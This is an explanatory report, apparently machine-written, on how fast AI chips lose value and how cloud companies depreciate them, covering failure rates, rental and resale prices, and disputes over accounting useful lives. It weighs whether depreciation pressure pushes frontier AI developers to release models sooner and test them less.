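# Chip depreciation and the pressure to release frontier AI models quickly

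## The argument and the terms it uses

The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, run on specialised chips that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each and lose most of their value within years. Many people hold that this loss of value pushes AI developers to train and sell models quickly, which leaves less time for safety testing. The argument matters most for two policy proposals, a pause in AI development and a requirement that developers obtain a licence before releasing a model. Companies will find both proposals harder to accept if ageing chips make every month of delay expensive.

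Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect to put $720–740 billion into capital expenditure, which is spending on things that last, such as buildings and equipment, in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The year's total is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Chips account for only part of this, since the figures also cover buildings and some spending unrelated to AI, but most of the money goes on equipment for AI data centres, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). The four-company total leaves out Oracle and many smaller buyers. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing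 power, described AI capital expenditure as a whole as approaching $1 trillion a year.

### From chip to released model

An accelerator, or chip for short, is a processor built to do the enormous amount of arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the chips run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. The main phase of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

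After training, the weights stay fixed and the chips use them to compute an answer to each customer's request. This is called inference, and it brings in most of the revenue. Newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes more chip time.

Pre-training produces a base model that is not yet fit to sell. In post-training, developers refine it with further examples and rewards for good outputs, usually alternating this with tests until the model meets their specifications. They then add surrounding software, such as filters that block harmful requests. Pre-release testing checks the finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The developer's own staff do much of this testing, and outside groups do some, with access that the developer grants voluntarily. Release comes last and puts a model version on the market. A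 model version is a fixed set of weights released under one name on one date. The stages overlap a good deal, so a shorter gap between the end of training and release does not always mean less testing.

Chips also run safety research and experiments that never become products. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models how developers divide their computing power, treats serving customers, improving models and making them safer as competing uses of one stock of chips. While chips run a safety test, they neither earn revenue nor advance the next model. For the first two uses, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference.

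### Depreciation, cash and lost value

In accounting, depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company expects to use it. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. If the company that buys it expects to use it for four years, it records an expense of $10,000 a year. If it expects to use the chip for eight years, the expense is $5,000 a year, and reported profit is higher even though the chip is the same. The number of years is the chip's useful life, and charging the same amount every year is called straight-line depreciation. The large cloud companies use this method by convention. US accounting rules allow any systematic and rational method, as National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) points out.

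A company that buys the chip outright pays $40,000 at the start, and the later yearly depreciation charges are not cash payments. If it borrowed to buy the chip, the loan agreement sets its payment dates, whatever useful life its accountants chose.

Economic depreciation is the actual fall in what the chip can earn or be sold for as it ages. Wear causes some of it. The rest is obsolescence, the loss of value that comes when something better appears, and a chip can suffer it while working perfectly. The three quantities can stand far apart. Suppose that Rajgopal's $40,000 chip would fetch $18,000 second-hand after two years (an invented price, though not an outlandish one):

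| After two years | Four-year useful life | Eight-year useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for the chip | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Depreciation charged so far | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Value still in the accounts | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Second-hand price | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Fall in second-hand price since purchase | $22,000 | $22,000 |

The columns differ only in their accounting rows. The investor Michael Burry and the large technology companies openly disagree about the chips' useful life, but the choice of useful life changes neither the cash nor the market price. The second-hand price does not settle what a chip is worth. Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin, and that specialised equipment may be worth far more to its present owner than to any buyer.

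Models also lose value, separately from chips. Weights do not wear out, so a model version loses value only through obsolescence. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that this takes months, while chips take years to lose their value. They treat models and chips as assets with different lives, and find no basis in their estimates for spreading the cost of a model over the life of the chips that trained it. The distinction matters because a developer may hurry to sell a model before rivals overtake it, and an observer could easily attribute that hurry to chip depreciation.

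In economics, a sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. The opportunity cost of using something one way is what it would have earned in its best other use. The common remark that a company "has to earn back" what it paid for its chips confuses the two. The part of the price that resale could not recover is sunk, so it gives an owner no reason to prefer one release date to another. But a chip whose rental price falls each year earns most of its income early, so leaving it idle for a month in its first year loses more income than doing so in its fourth. This lost income is an opportunity cost, and it gives an owner a reason to hurry. Debt can add another reason, because a borrower who misses payments may lose the chips or the company.

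### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Most of the chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. It also includes the owners listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The estimates are rough, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily.

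| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Parent company, Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own, now part of SpaceX |

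A fall in the value of chips therefore affects these companies differently. Google owns the chips its developers use, so it bears the loss directly, and it can move those chips between training models, ranking advertisements and serving outside cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents under long-term contracts and had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It therefore does not bear the loss as an owner. *AI companies are locking in hundreds of billions* (Mark, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion over the coming decade, about 80% of which it either cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A contract under which the buyer pays for agreed capacity regardless of use is called a take-or-pay contract. A developer bound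 by one has a fixed bill rather than a machine that is losing value, though either may make a developer want revenue early.

### The chain of claims

Set out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. AI chips lose value fast, mainly because better chips keep appearing.
2. Their owners must therefore earn back the cost within a few years.
3. The owners pass this pressure on to developers, through prices and fixed payments.
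4. Developers under this pressure release models sooner than they otherwise would.
5. Sooner release leaves less time for pre-release testing.
6. The same pressure makes a pause or a licensing rule costlier for companies to accept.

Each step of the argument can fail while the others hold. A chip may drop out of frontier training and still earn good money elsewhere. Experts who spoke to CNN for *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought that chips could train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a study of AI investment in the national accounts, also describes this redeployment and concludes that it substantially eases the worry about depreciation. Owners may also recover their costs from customers other than frontier developers, at least while demand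 stays strong. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably did not go to frontier developers.

Heavy fixed payments do not necessarily lead a developer to release a model sooner, either. A company that owes the same rent whether it launches in March or in June does not reduce the bill by launching in March. It gains three months of sales from the new model, minus what its older models and other uses of the chips would have earned in that time, and the difference could be large or small. At least one company has clearly chosen delay. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Mark recounts, internal tests found that the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. This shows that a company can resist the pressure to release quickly, although one case is not enough to conclude that the pressure is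 weak.

The claim that earlier release leads to less testing needs its own evidence, because a developer could instead save time in training or test while training is still under way. Some outside testers report having days where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The article attributes this to the pace of development, the cost of computing power and the voluntary basis of testers' access, and does not list chip depreciation as a cause.

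Even real time pressure would not establish how large the danger is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, compares the time between one important change in AI capability reaching users and the next with the time society needs to assess and respond to such a change. There is a mismatch when the first interval is shorter than the second. The paper does not infer from a mismatch that safeguards are inadequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back until further controls are ready.

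The cost of a pause depends on what it forbids. A ban on training larger models would still let companies use their chips to serve existing models to customers, but a halt to all use of frontier models would cut off much more income.

### Who has made the argument

Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, an article for the news outlet Axios, comes closest to stating the whole argument publicly. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years and writes that frontier developers must earn a profit on that investment, "which means outpacing competitors". The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that only a series of better models could justify. It covers the later steps of the argument, in which investment leads to haste and haste weakens safety, but it does not mention chip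 depreciation, and its reasoning does not depend on it.

Most writing about the ageing of chips is concerned with investment rather than safety testing. The Star's *AI's US$400bil problem* (2025) asks whether the industry has been too optimistic about how long its chips will last, and so whether its investment is wise. An economist quoted by CNN said that whether the boom is a bubble "partially depends on the lifespan of these investments". *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives reasons to think that the chips last only one to three years, then discusses how realistic depreciation schedules would affect company earnings.

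The link between chip depreciation and hurried releases is more often assumed than argued. People worried about safety point to financial pressure, while those worried about the finances point to chip depreciation, and readers of both can easily infer the connection. The link may still be real, but heavy spending can also lead to early release in other ways. Epoch AI describes one in an essay on the growth of computing power. Because the returns on AI are so uncertain, investors prefer to invest in stages, deciding on each new stage after they see what the products already released earn. A developer that needs the next round of funding then has a reason to release early, even if its chips never lost value.

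## How long AI chips work and how fast they lose value

People who disagree about how long an AI chip lasts are often talking about different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to be worth running. Its frontier life, usually the shortest, ends when developers stop choosing it to train their most capable models. Companies also estimate a useful life for their accounts, typically five or six years.

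Most of the evidence concerns Nvidia's chips. The main ones here, from oldest to newest generation, are the V100, A100, H100 and B200. Nvidia names its generations after scientists, so the H100 is a Hopper chip and the B200 is a Blackwell chip.

### How often chips fail

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced 4 of its 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of its 608 H100s in 146 days. That is about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year. These rates are rough because so few chips were replaced, and the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. The chips were also used fairly lightly, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

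Delta's logs record 14,821 critical errors on the A100s over the same period, or about 3,700 for every chip replaced. These errors can crash a job and force an operator to restart the machine, but they rarely require replacing the chip. More than half were memory-management errors, which faulty user code can also trigger. When a row of memory fails, the chip can usually switch to a spare at the next restart.

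Critics of chip spending often overlook this difference when they cite Meta's training of Llama 3. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. At that rate, these two kinds of fault would cause about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips, which people have repeated as a 9% annual failure rate.

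But Meta was counting stoppages. In a large training run the chips work in step, so a fault in one can halt all the others until engineers restart the run from its last saved state. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) notes that a memory error on one GPU can jeopardise a job running on up to 100,000 GPUs. In an earlier Meta run, hardware errors occurred on 18 of 55 days. At Delta's replacement rate for H100s, Meta would have replaced about 20 chips in the Llama 3 cluster over the 54 days, whereas chips and their memory caused 220 stoppages.

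*Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports on errors in older chips, the 27,756 V100s in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer. Between January 2020 and May 2022, 112 of the chips (0.4%) had at least one double-bit error, a kind of memory corruption that the chip can detect but not correct. This error rate is a poor measure of replacements, although operators did take 11 of the 33 chips with repeated errors out of service. Zeoli spreads the 0.4% over five and a half years of operation, more than twice the period that the logs cover.

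The monthly number of double-bit errors on Summit stayed roughly level as the chips aged. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* raises the possibility that extreme heat wears chips out early, but Oles and colleagues found no significant link between high temperatures and these errors. They found more errors on chips that had been used more heavily over their lives, and compare this to the mileage on a car. Summit's chips were lightly used, with average power use clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, all below the 80 watts that the study takes as a sign that a job is really using the chip. Frontier training clusters use their chips much more heavily, so their failure rates may well be higher.

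### How long owners keep them

Cloud companies have kept some chips in service for a long time. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, the generation before the V100, on 21 September 2026 after nine years. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025 after eight years, and both clouds dropped the even older K80 after about seven. None of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. Software may have been one reason, since Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation in new versions of CUDA, its programming platform, a month before Azure retired the V100. These ages are for each product as a whole, so a V100 that Azure bought late was in service for less than eight years.

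Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) report in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* that France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its GPUs for intensive computing for five to six years, keeping them busy 85–94% of the time, then moves them to lighter work for several more years. The researchers assume a total life of ten years for its newest chips, H100s.

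Zeoli traces the often-repeated claim that AI chips last one to three years at high utilisation to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. This is good evidence that such chips can last that long, but it doesn't show how many of the original batch still work.

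Old chips can also be useful to a new owner. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a 128-GPU cluster entirely from second-hand parts, with V100s that data centres had discarded, and used it to serve language models for a year. They stress-tested the chips first, rejected the weak ones and kept 10% extra as spares. They say data centres typically decommission GPUs about three years after shipment, in line with the warranty, while the chips still work.

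Chips' useful life at the frontier is shorter than any of these periods. The experts who spoke to CNN put it at 18 months to three years, and the Llama 3 interruptions suggest one reason. A developer that trains on older, slower chips needs more of them to finish in the same time, and each extra chip can fail and halt the run. Cui and colleagues found that even a simulated month-long job on 608 H100s needed about 5% extra chips to keep running through failures, if each recovery took 2.2 hours. Answering chatbot requests is easier to move to older chips, because a failure interrupts only the requests on that machine.

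### What the market pays

Rents are the best guide to a chip's value in its early years, when few used ones are for sale. The table tracks the hourly rent of one H100. Most of the figures come from Zeoli. A Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), gives a price from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two measures for the same month.

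| Date | Price per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8.00 | Terms not stated | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot (short-term) | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn cloud rental | 정 |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot | Zeoli |
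| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |

The $8 and $1.70 prices are for different products, so the fall of nearly 80% in a little over two years is not a like-for-like comparison. A customer who commits for a year normally pays less per hour than one who can leave at any time. The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 is like-for-like, an increase of 38% in five months. Prices are also volatile. Ornn's price rose 22% in the month to 7 September, and the gap between the two October measures is larger than most of the movements people argue about. At the end of November, H100 rents were still rising from week to week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour.

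The H100, a four-year-old model, gained value because new chips were in short supply, though Ornn remarked that an ordinary depreciation model would have its value falling. Old and new chips can do much of the same work at different speeds, so the rent for one limits the rent for the other. If a B200 does twice as much in an hour as an H100, a customer who can get either will pay at most half as much for the H100. On the two language models that Cao and colleagues tested, a B200 did roughly double the work of an H100, and in early September it rented for $6.75 an hour, about double the H100's rent. During 2026 companies could not get enough of the newest chips, so rents for those chips rose and customers who had missed out turned to H100s. A larger supply of new chips would push both rents down again.

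Resale prices tell a harsher story about chips that are more than three or four years old. Cao and colleagues collected listings from eBay. A V100 that cost $10,000 at launch sold for about $60 in March 2026, a fall of more than 99%. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory had gone from $12,000 to $1,900, a fall of 84%. They fitted the prices to the curve

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months and τ is the age at which the price has dropped to 37% of P₀. If β equals 1, the chip loses the same percentage every month. If β is above 1, the loss speeds up with age. Their estimates of β are 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, with τ at 48 and 62 months.

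The resale price curves are good evidence that a chip's value collapses late in its life. They are of little use for the first three years, when an owner is trying to recover the cost, because the data start three to four years after release, when large owners begin selling their chips in bulk. The early part of the A100 curve, which implies that a two-year-old chip would sell for almost its full launch price, is therefore guesswork. At least one used price is available for the H100, $18,500 in March 2026, which is about 58% of the chip's 2024 list price.

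### When an old chip is still worth running

The purchase price is a sunk cost, so the basic rule is to keep an old chip while the rent it earns exceeds its running cost. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post about AI hardware, takes the same rule from Bitcoin mining, where a machine is obsolete once the coins it mines are worth less than the electricity it uses.

Amazon, for example, rented out the A100 chip for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli puts the rent in September 2026 at $1.02 to $1.58. Running one costs about $0.05 an hour for electricity and $0.36 for space in a data centre. At the lowest rent, the owner keeps about $0.61 an hour after paying for both.

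An owner probably has to pay for the space even when no customer is using the chip. If so, an A100 rented at $1.02 an hour covers its costs when customers use it for 37% of the hours in a year. At 70%, it earns about $2,800 a year after these costs, so it takes roughly eight months of renting to earn more than the $1,900 the owner could get by selling the 40-gigabyte version. Staff and repairs would reduce this profit but are unlikely to eliminate it. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip came out.

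The rule changes when electricity or space is scarce. The old chip then takes up a place that a new one could use, so its owner should compare its earnings with what a new chip would earn there, minus the new chip's price. An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts and a B200 of 1,000, so the power for five A100s can run two B200s. At the high end of the rents above, five A100s bring in $7.90 an hour and two B200s bring in $19.04. If the chips are rented 70% of the time, the swap adds about $68,000 a year. Two B200s cost about $150,000 at the system price Cao and colleagues give, so the owner would recover the cost in a little over two years if rents stayed the same.

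*Depreciation* cites a lowest price of $2.80 an hour for a B200 in 2025. At that price, two B200s would earn $5.60 an hour, less than the five A100s they replaced, even before counting the purchase price. A shortage of chips therefore tends to lengthen an old chip's economic life, and a shortage of power tends to shorten it. In 2026 the largest buyers have faced both shortages.

### A new generation every year

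Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release a new AI chip every year instead of about every two years. Each generation does more work for the same electricity. Once enough new chips are available, customers will pay less to rent old ones. When data center slots are scarce, keeping an old chip in one also means giving up more of the income a new chip could earn there.

In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away". Eighteen months later, Blackwell chips were in use around the world, Hopper rental prices were rising, and Huang was describing Nvidia's hardware as a durable asset in high rental demand. *Depreciation* found his 2025 prediction fairly credible. It estimated that a lender that seized a chip after a year might resell it for only 20% of its purchase price, far less than used H100s were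 selling for in March 2026.

The post's comparison with Bitcoin mining machines, whose economic life it puts at about 16 months, helps explain why it was too pessimistic. The Bitcoin network issues new coins at a set rate however many machines are mining, so each faster machine takes income from the older ones. Demand for AI computing has no such limit, and in 2026 it grew faster than the supply of new chips. If demand stalled while Nvidia kept releasing new chips every year, AI chips would start to lose value more like mining machines do.

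A company that buys most of its chips in a single year takes a large risk, because they will all become outdated at the same time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave this as a reason for spreading out purchases, saying in a November 2025 interview that he did not want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation. New chips also need more power and cooling than many older data centres can provide, so an owner cannot always install them in place of old ones. Buying in stages lets a company design each new building for the chips available at the time, but it leaves the company with less computing power in the meantime.

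### Is three years the right figure?

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports his figures for the H100, which made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman accepts that the chips can physically run for much longer, but he thinks newer ones make them unprofitable, particularly for companies short of electricity.

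Brightman's test is stricter than the retirement rule. It requires a chip's revenue to cover running costs, a yearly share of the purchase price and a return on the money invested. The test is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy a chip, but a chip that fails it can still be well worth keeping.

Zeoli's example of an H100 bought in late 2023 shows how much the two tests can differ. The chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and customers rent it for 70% of the hours in a year. In its fourth year, at $2.35 an hour, it earns about $12,000 above running costs. Subtracting a sixth of the purchase price and an assumed 10% return on the half not yet written off leaves about $3,300, so the chip passes Brightman's test. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, it would earn about $8,000 above running costs and fail by roughly $700, but its owner would still be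 about $8,000 a year better off keeping it on than switching it off. A three-year life is therefore possible under Brightman's definition, but the result depends heavily on which date's rent is used.

*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises the research firm Alpine Macro's case for longer chip lives. Better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. Demand for inference is growing, and a larger number of old chips can often do that work in place of a few new ones. Chinese buyers, who have trouble getting the best chips, are another market for old ones.

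The speeds that Cao and colleagues measured imply that about 17 V100s can match one H100 on a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), but that it takes about 200 on a model with 70 billion. V100s are cheap enough that the purchase price is hardly an obstacle, but they use so much more energy per word of output that the cluster makes financial sense only where electricity is cheap. As customers move to larger models, old chips with little memory may lose value faster than their physical condition would suggest.

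On balance, this evidence suggests that the A100's economic life is well over three years, and that the H100's probably is too if rents stay near their 2026 level. The early years still matter to an owner. On Zeoli's figures, the H100 bought in 2023 had earned back its price after about 17 months, and half of its expected six-year income arrived in the first two years. Its owner was lucky to buy during a shortage. A $40,000 chip that rented for $2.35 an hour from the start would take more than three years to pay for itself, and at $1.70 an hour it would take five.

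## What company accounts record, and whether it changes decisions

A company normally records the same depreciation expense for an H100 each year, regardless of how much the chip earns, and that expense depends on the useful life the company chooses. Investors have argued about this choice since November 2025, when Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of extending useful lives to inflate their profits.

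### The useful lives in the accounts

The large buyers group AI chips with ordinary servers and, in most cases, networking equipment when they report useful lives, so the figures below are not specific to AI chips. Sean (2026) took most of the figures from the companies' latest annual reports for *GPU Depreciation Explained*, an article for the investment website Second Order. The Oracle row comes from Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), which gives a single range of useful lives for everything from computers to buildings.

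| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Effect the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some | Five to six years from 1 January 2024; back to five for some from 1 January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most to 5.5 years from 1 January 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its 2025 report | – |
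| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in its report for the year to June 2026 | – |
| Oracle | One to 40 years for all property and equipment | None in its policies for the year to May 2026 | – |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six years from 1 January 2023 | $20 million less expense in 2023 |

Sean's list, which he last reviewed on 5 October 2026, contains no change after January 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and CoreWeave will publish their next annual reports in early 2027.

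For years before the dispute began, cloud companies had been lengthening the useful lives they assigned to servers. Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and other large cloud companies followed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all reached six years by 2023 or 2024, before most of the spending on AI. The six-year figure was therefore mainly a judgement about ordinary servers, which the companies then applied to AI chips. SiliconANGLE's analysts expect the large companies to settle on five years as Nvidia brings out new chips faster. Among the neoclouds, Lambda already uses five years and Nebius four.

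On the same day, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumed for some servers and networking equipment, and Meta lengthened the one it assumed for servers. Amazon made the change because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. The extra depreciation rose from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $392 million in the third, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Over all of 2025, the change reduced Amazon's net income by $1.0 billion. Meta had used four to five years in 2023 and five in 2024. Its move to 5.5 years added $2.59 billion to net income, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

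### The dispute over $176 billion

Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review, he based the estimate on his belief that the hardware's real economic life is closer to two or three years, not the four to six used in the accounts. The shorter life would roughly double the yearly charge on each chip. Burry made the estimate before the largest buyers raised their plans for 2026. The four largest expected to spend at least $640 billion in January, and about $80–100 billion more in Fitzgerald's October count, so the same method would probably give a larger number now.

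Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years based on how long they have seen the chips last and stay in use. Nvidia has an interest in that answer, since buyers will pay more for a chip that lasts longer. But the rental prices and service records of older chips fit Nvidia's figures better than Burry's. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was still arguing against Burry in November 2026, saying that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

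The accusation of fraud has less support than the estimate. US rules treat a change in an asset's useful life as a change in accounting estimate, which the company must be able to support, not as the correction of an error. Companies can also choose different useful lives for similar machines if they plan to use them differently. Amazon and Meta both disclosed their changes and how much these affected profits.

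In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article for the accounting website The Footnotes Analyst, Cooper (2026) finds no good reason to think the useful lives are unreasonable. He argues that a company planning to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected resale price from the cost before spreading the rest over those years. If it expects to recover half of $40,000, it charges $6,667 a year, the same as a company that keeps the chip for six years and expects nothing at the end. Cooper also thinks managers have a reason to be realistic, because a life that is too long will later force them to raise the charge or report a loss when they retire the machines. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early, in addition to the higher depreciation from shortening useful lives.

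Cooper objects to the accounting rules. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, but US rules do not. Suppose a $40,000 system consists of $24,000 of parts that last four years and $16,000 of parts that last nine (the split is invented). The average life, weighted by cost, is six years, which gives a depreciation charge of $6,667 a year. Depreciating the two groups separately gives $7,778 in each of the first four years. A company could therefore calculate the average honestly and still report too little cost in the early years.

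He also objects to how companies handle a change of estimate. They apply the new life only to the cost they have not yet charged, and leave past years unchanged. A $40,000 chip with a five-year life is charged at $8,000 a year, so $24,000 remains after two years. If the owner then extends the life to 5.5 years, it spreads that $24,000 over the remaining 3.5 years, and the annual charge falls by 14%, to $6,857. Had the owner used 5.5 years from the start, the charge would have been only 9% lower, at $7,273. Part of Meta's gain in 2025 came from this kind of catch-up on equipment it already owned.

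Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider can learn, and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it does not rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to read, and because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. He thinks that even if old chips still work, this does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays off. A company could spread the cost of its chips sensibly and still earn less on them than its investors could get elsewhere. It might also need to spend more than its depreciation charge just to keep up with competitors. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough for investors to test each of these points separately.

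### One chip under two schedules

Zeoli's example of an H100 bought for $40,000 in the second half of 2023 shows how much the depreciation charge can differ from the cash the chip earns. Zeoli compares straight-line depreciation with sum-of-years-digits, a textbook method that charges more at the start. For a six-year life, the digits from 1 to 6 add up to 21, so the owner charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on, down to 1/21 in the sixth. The cash figures below are rent minus running costs, and the last three assume that the rent stays at $2.35 an hour.

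| Year | Cash earned | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $25,833 | $11,429 | $21,071 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $11,133 | $9,524 | $8,276 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $8,033 | $7,619 | $7,081 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $5,714 | $6,286 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $3,810 | $8,190 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $1,905 | $10,095 |
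| Total | $101,000 | $40,000 | $61,000 | $40,000 | $61,000 |

The straight-line charge equals 21% of the chip's cash in the first year and 56% in the fourth, so the chip looks much less profitable as it ages, although only its rent has changed. Sum-of-years-digits, which Zeoli argues follows the cash closely, fits better in the first year, when the chip earns 32% of its lifetime cash. That method charges 29% of the chip's cost in that year, compared with 17% under straight-line. But this chip's cash drops steeply and then levels off, and straight-line fits better in years two, three and six.

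The difference matters more for a whole fleet. An owner with equal numbers of chips in each of the six years would charge 40% of the cash they earn as depreciation under either method. If its purchases have instead grown by 50% a year, then for every 100 chips in their first year, it has 67 in their second and only 13 in their sixth. About 61% of the fleet is then in the two years when a chip earns most, and the straight-line charge is only 31% of the cash, or 29% if growth is 75% a year. The sum-of-years-digits charge is 40% or 41% in all three cases. Zeoli concludes that straight-line depreciation adds about ten percentage points to the profit margin of a fast-growing fleet, and that the fleet will lose them when growth stops, even if every chip keeps working.

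The large fleets are growing about this fast. Meta's servers and network assets, measured at cost, rose 43% in 2025, from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. But the ten points also depend on rents falling as chips age. If the H100 had rented for $2.35 an hour throughout, it would have earned about $12,000 every year, and the straight-line charge would have been 56% of the cash however fast the fleet grew. Zeoli's chip had an unusually good first year, and H100 rents rose for much of 2026, so the effect is probably smaller for chips bought more recently.

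US rules also require a company to write equipment down if the cash it expects from using and finally selling it is less than the value left in the accounts, according to Rajgopal. Zeoli's H100 has $20,000 left in the accounts after three years. Assuming no resale value, it would fail this test only if its owner expected the rent to average less than about $1.49 an hour over the next three years. Even the October 2025 low of $1.70 would be enough to pass. The test is lenient because it counts a dollar received in three years as equal to a dollar now. Companies also usually apply it to groups of assets, so a profitable machine can make up for an unprofitable one. Oracle recorded no significant write-downs of property in the three years to May 2026.

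### Does the charge change what companies do?

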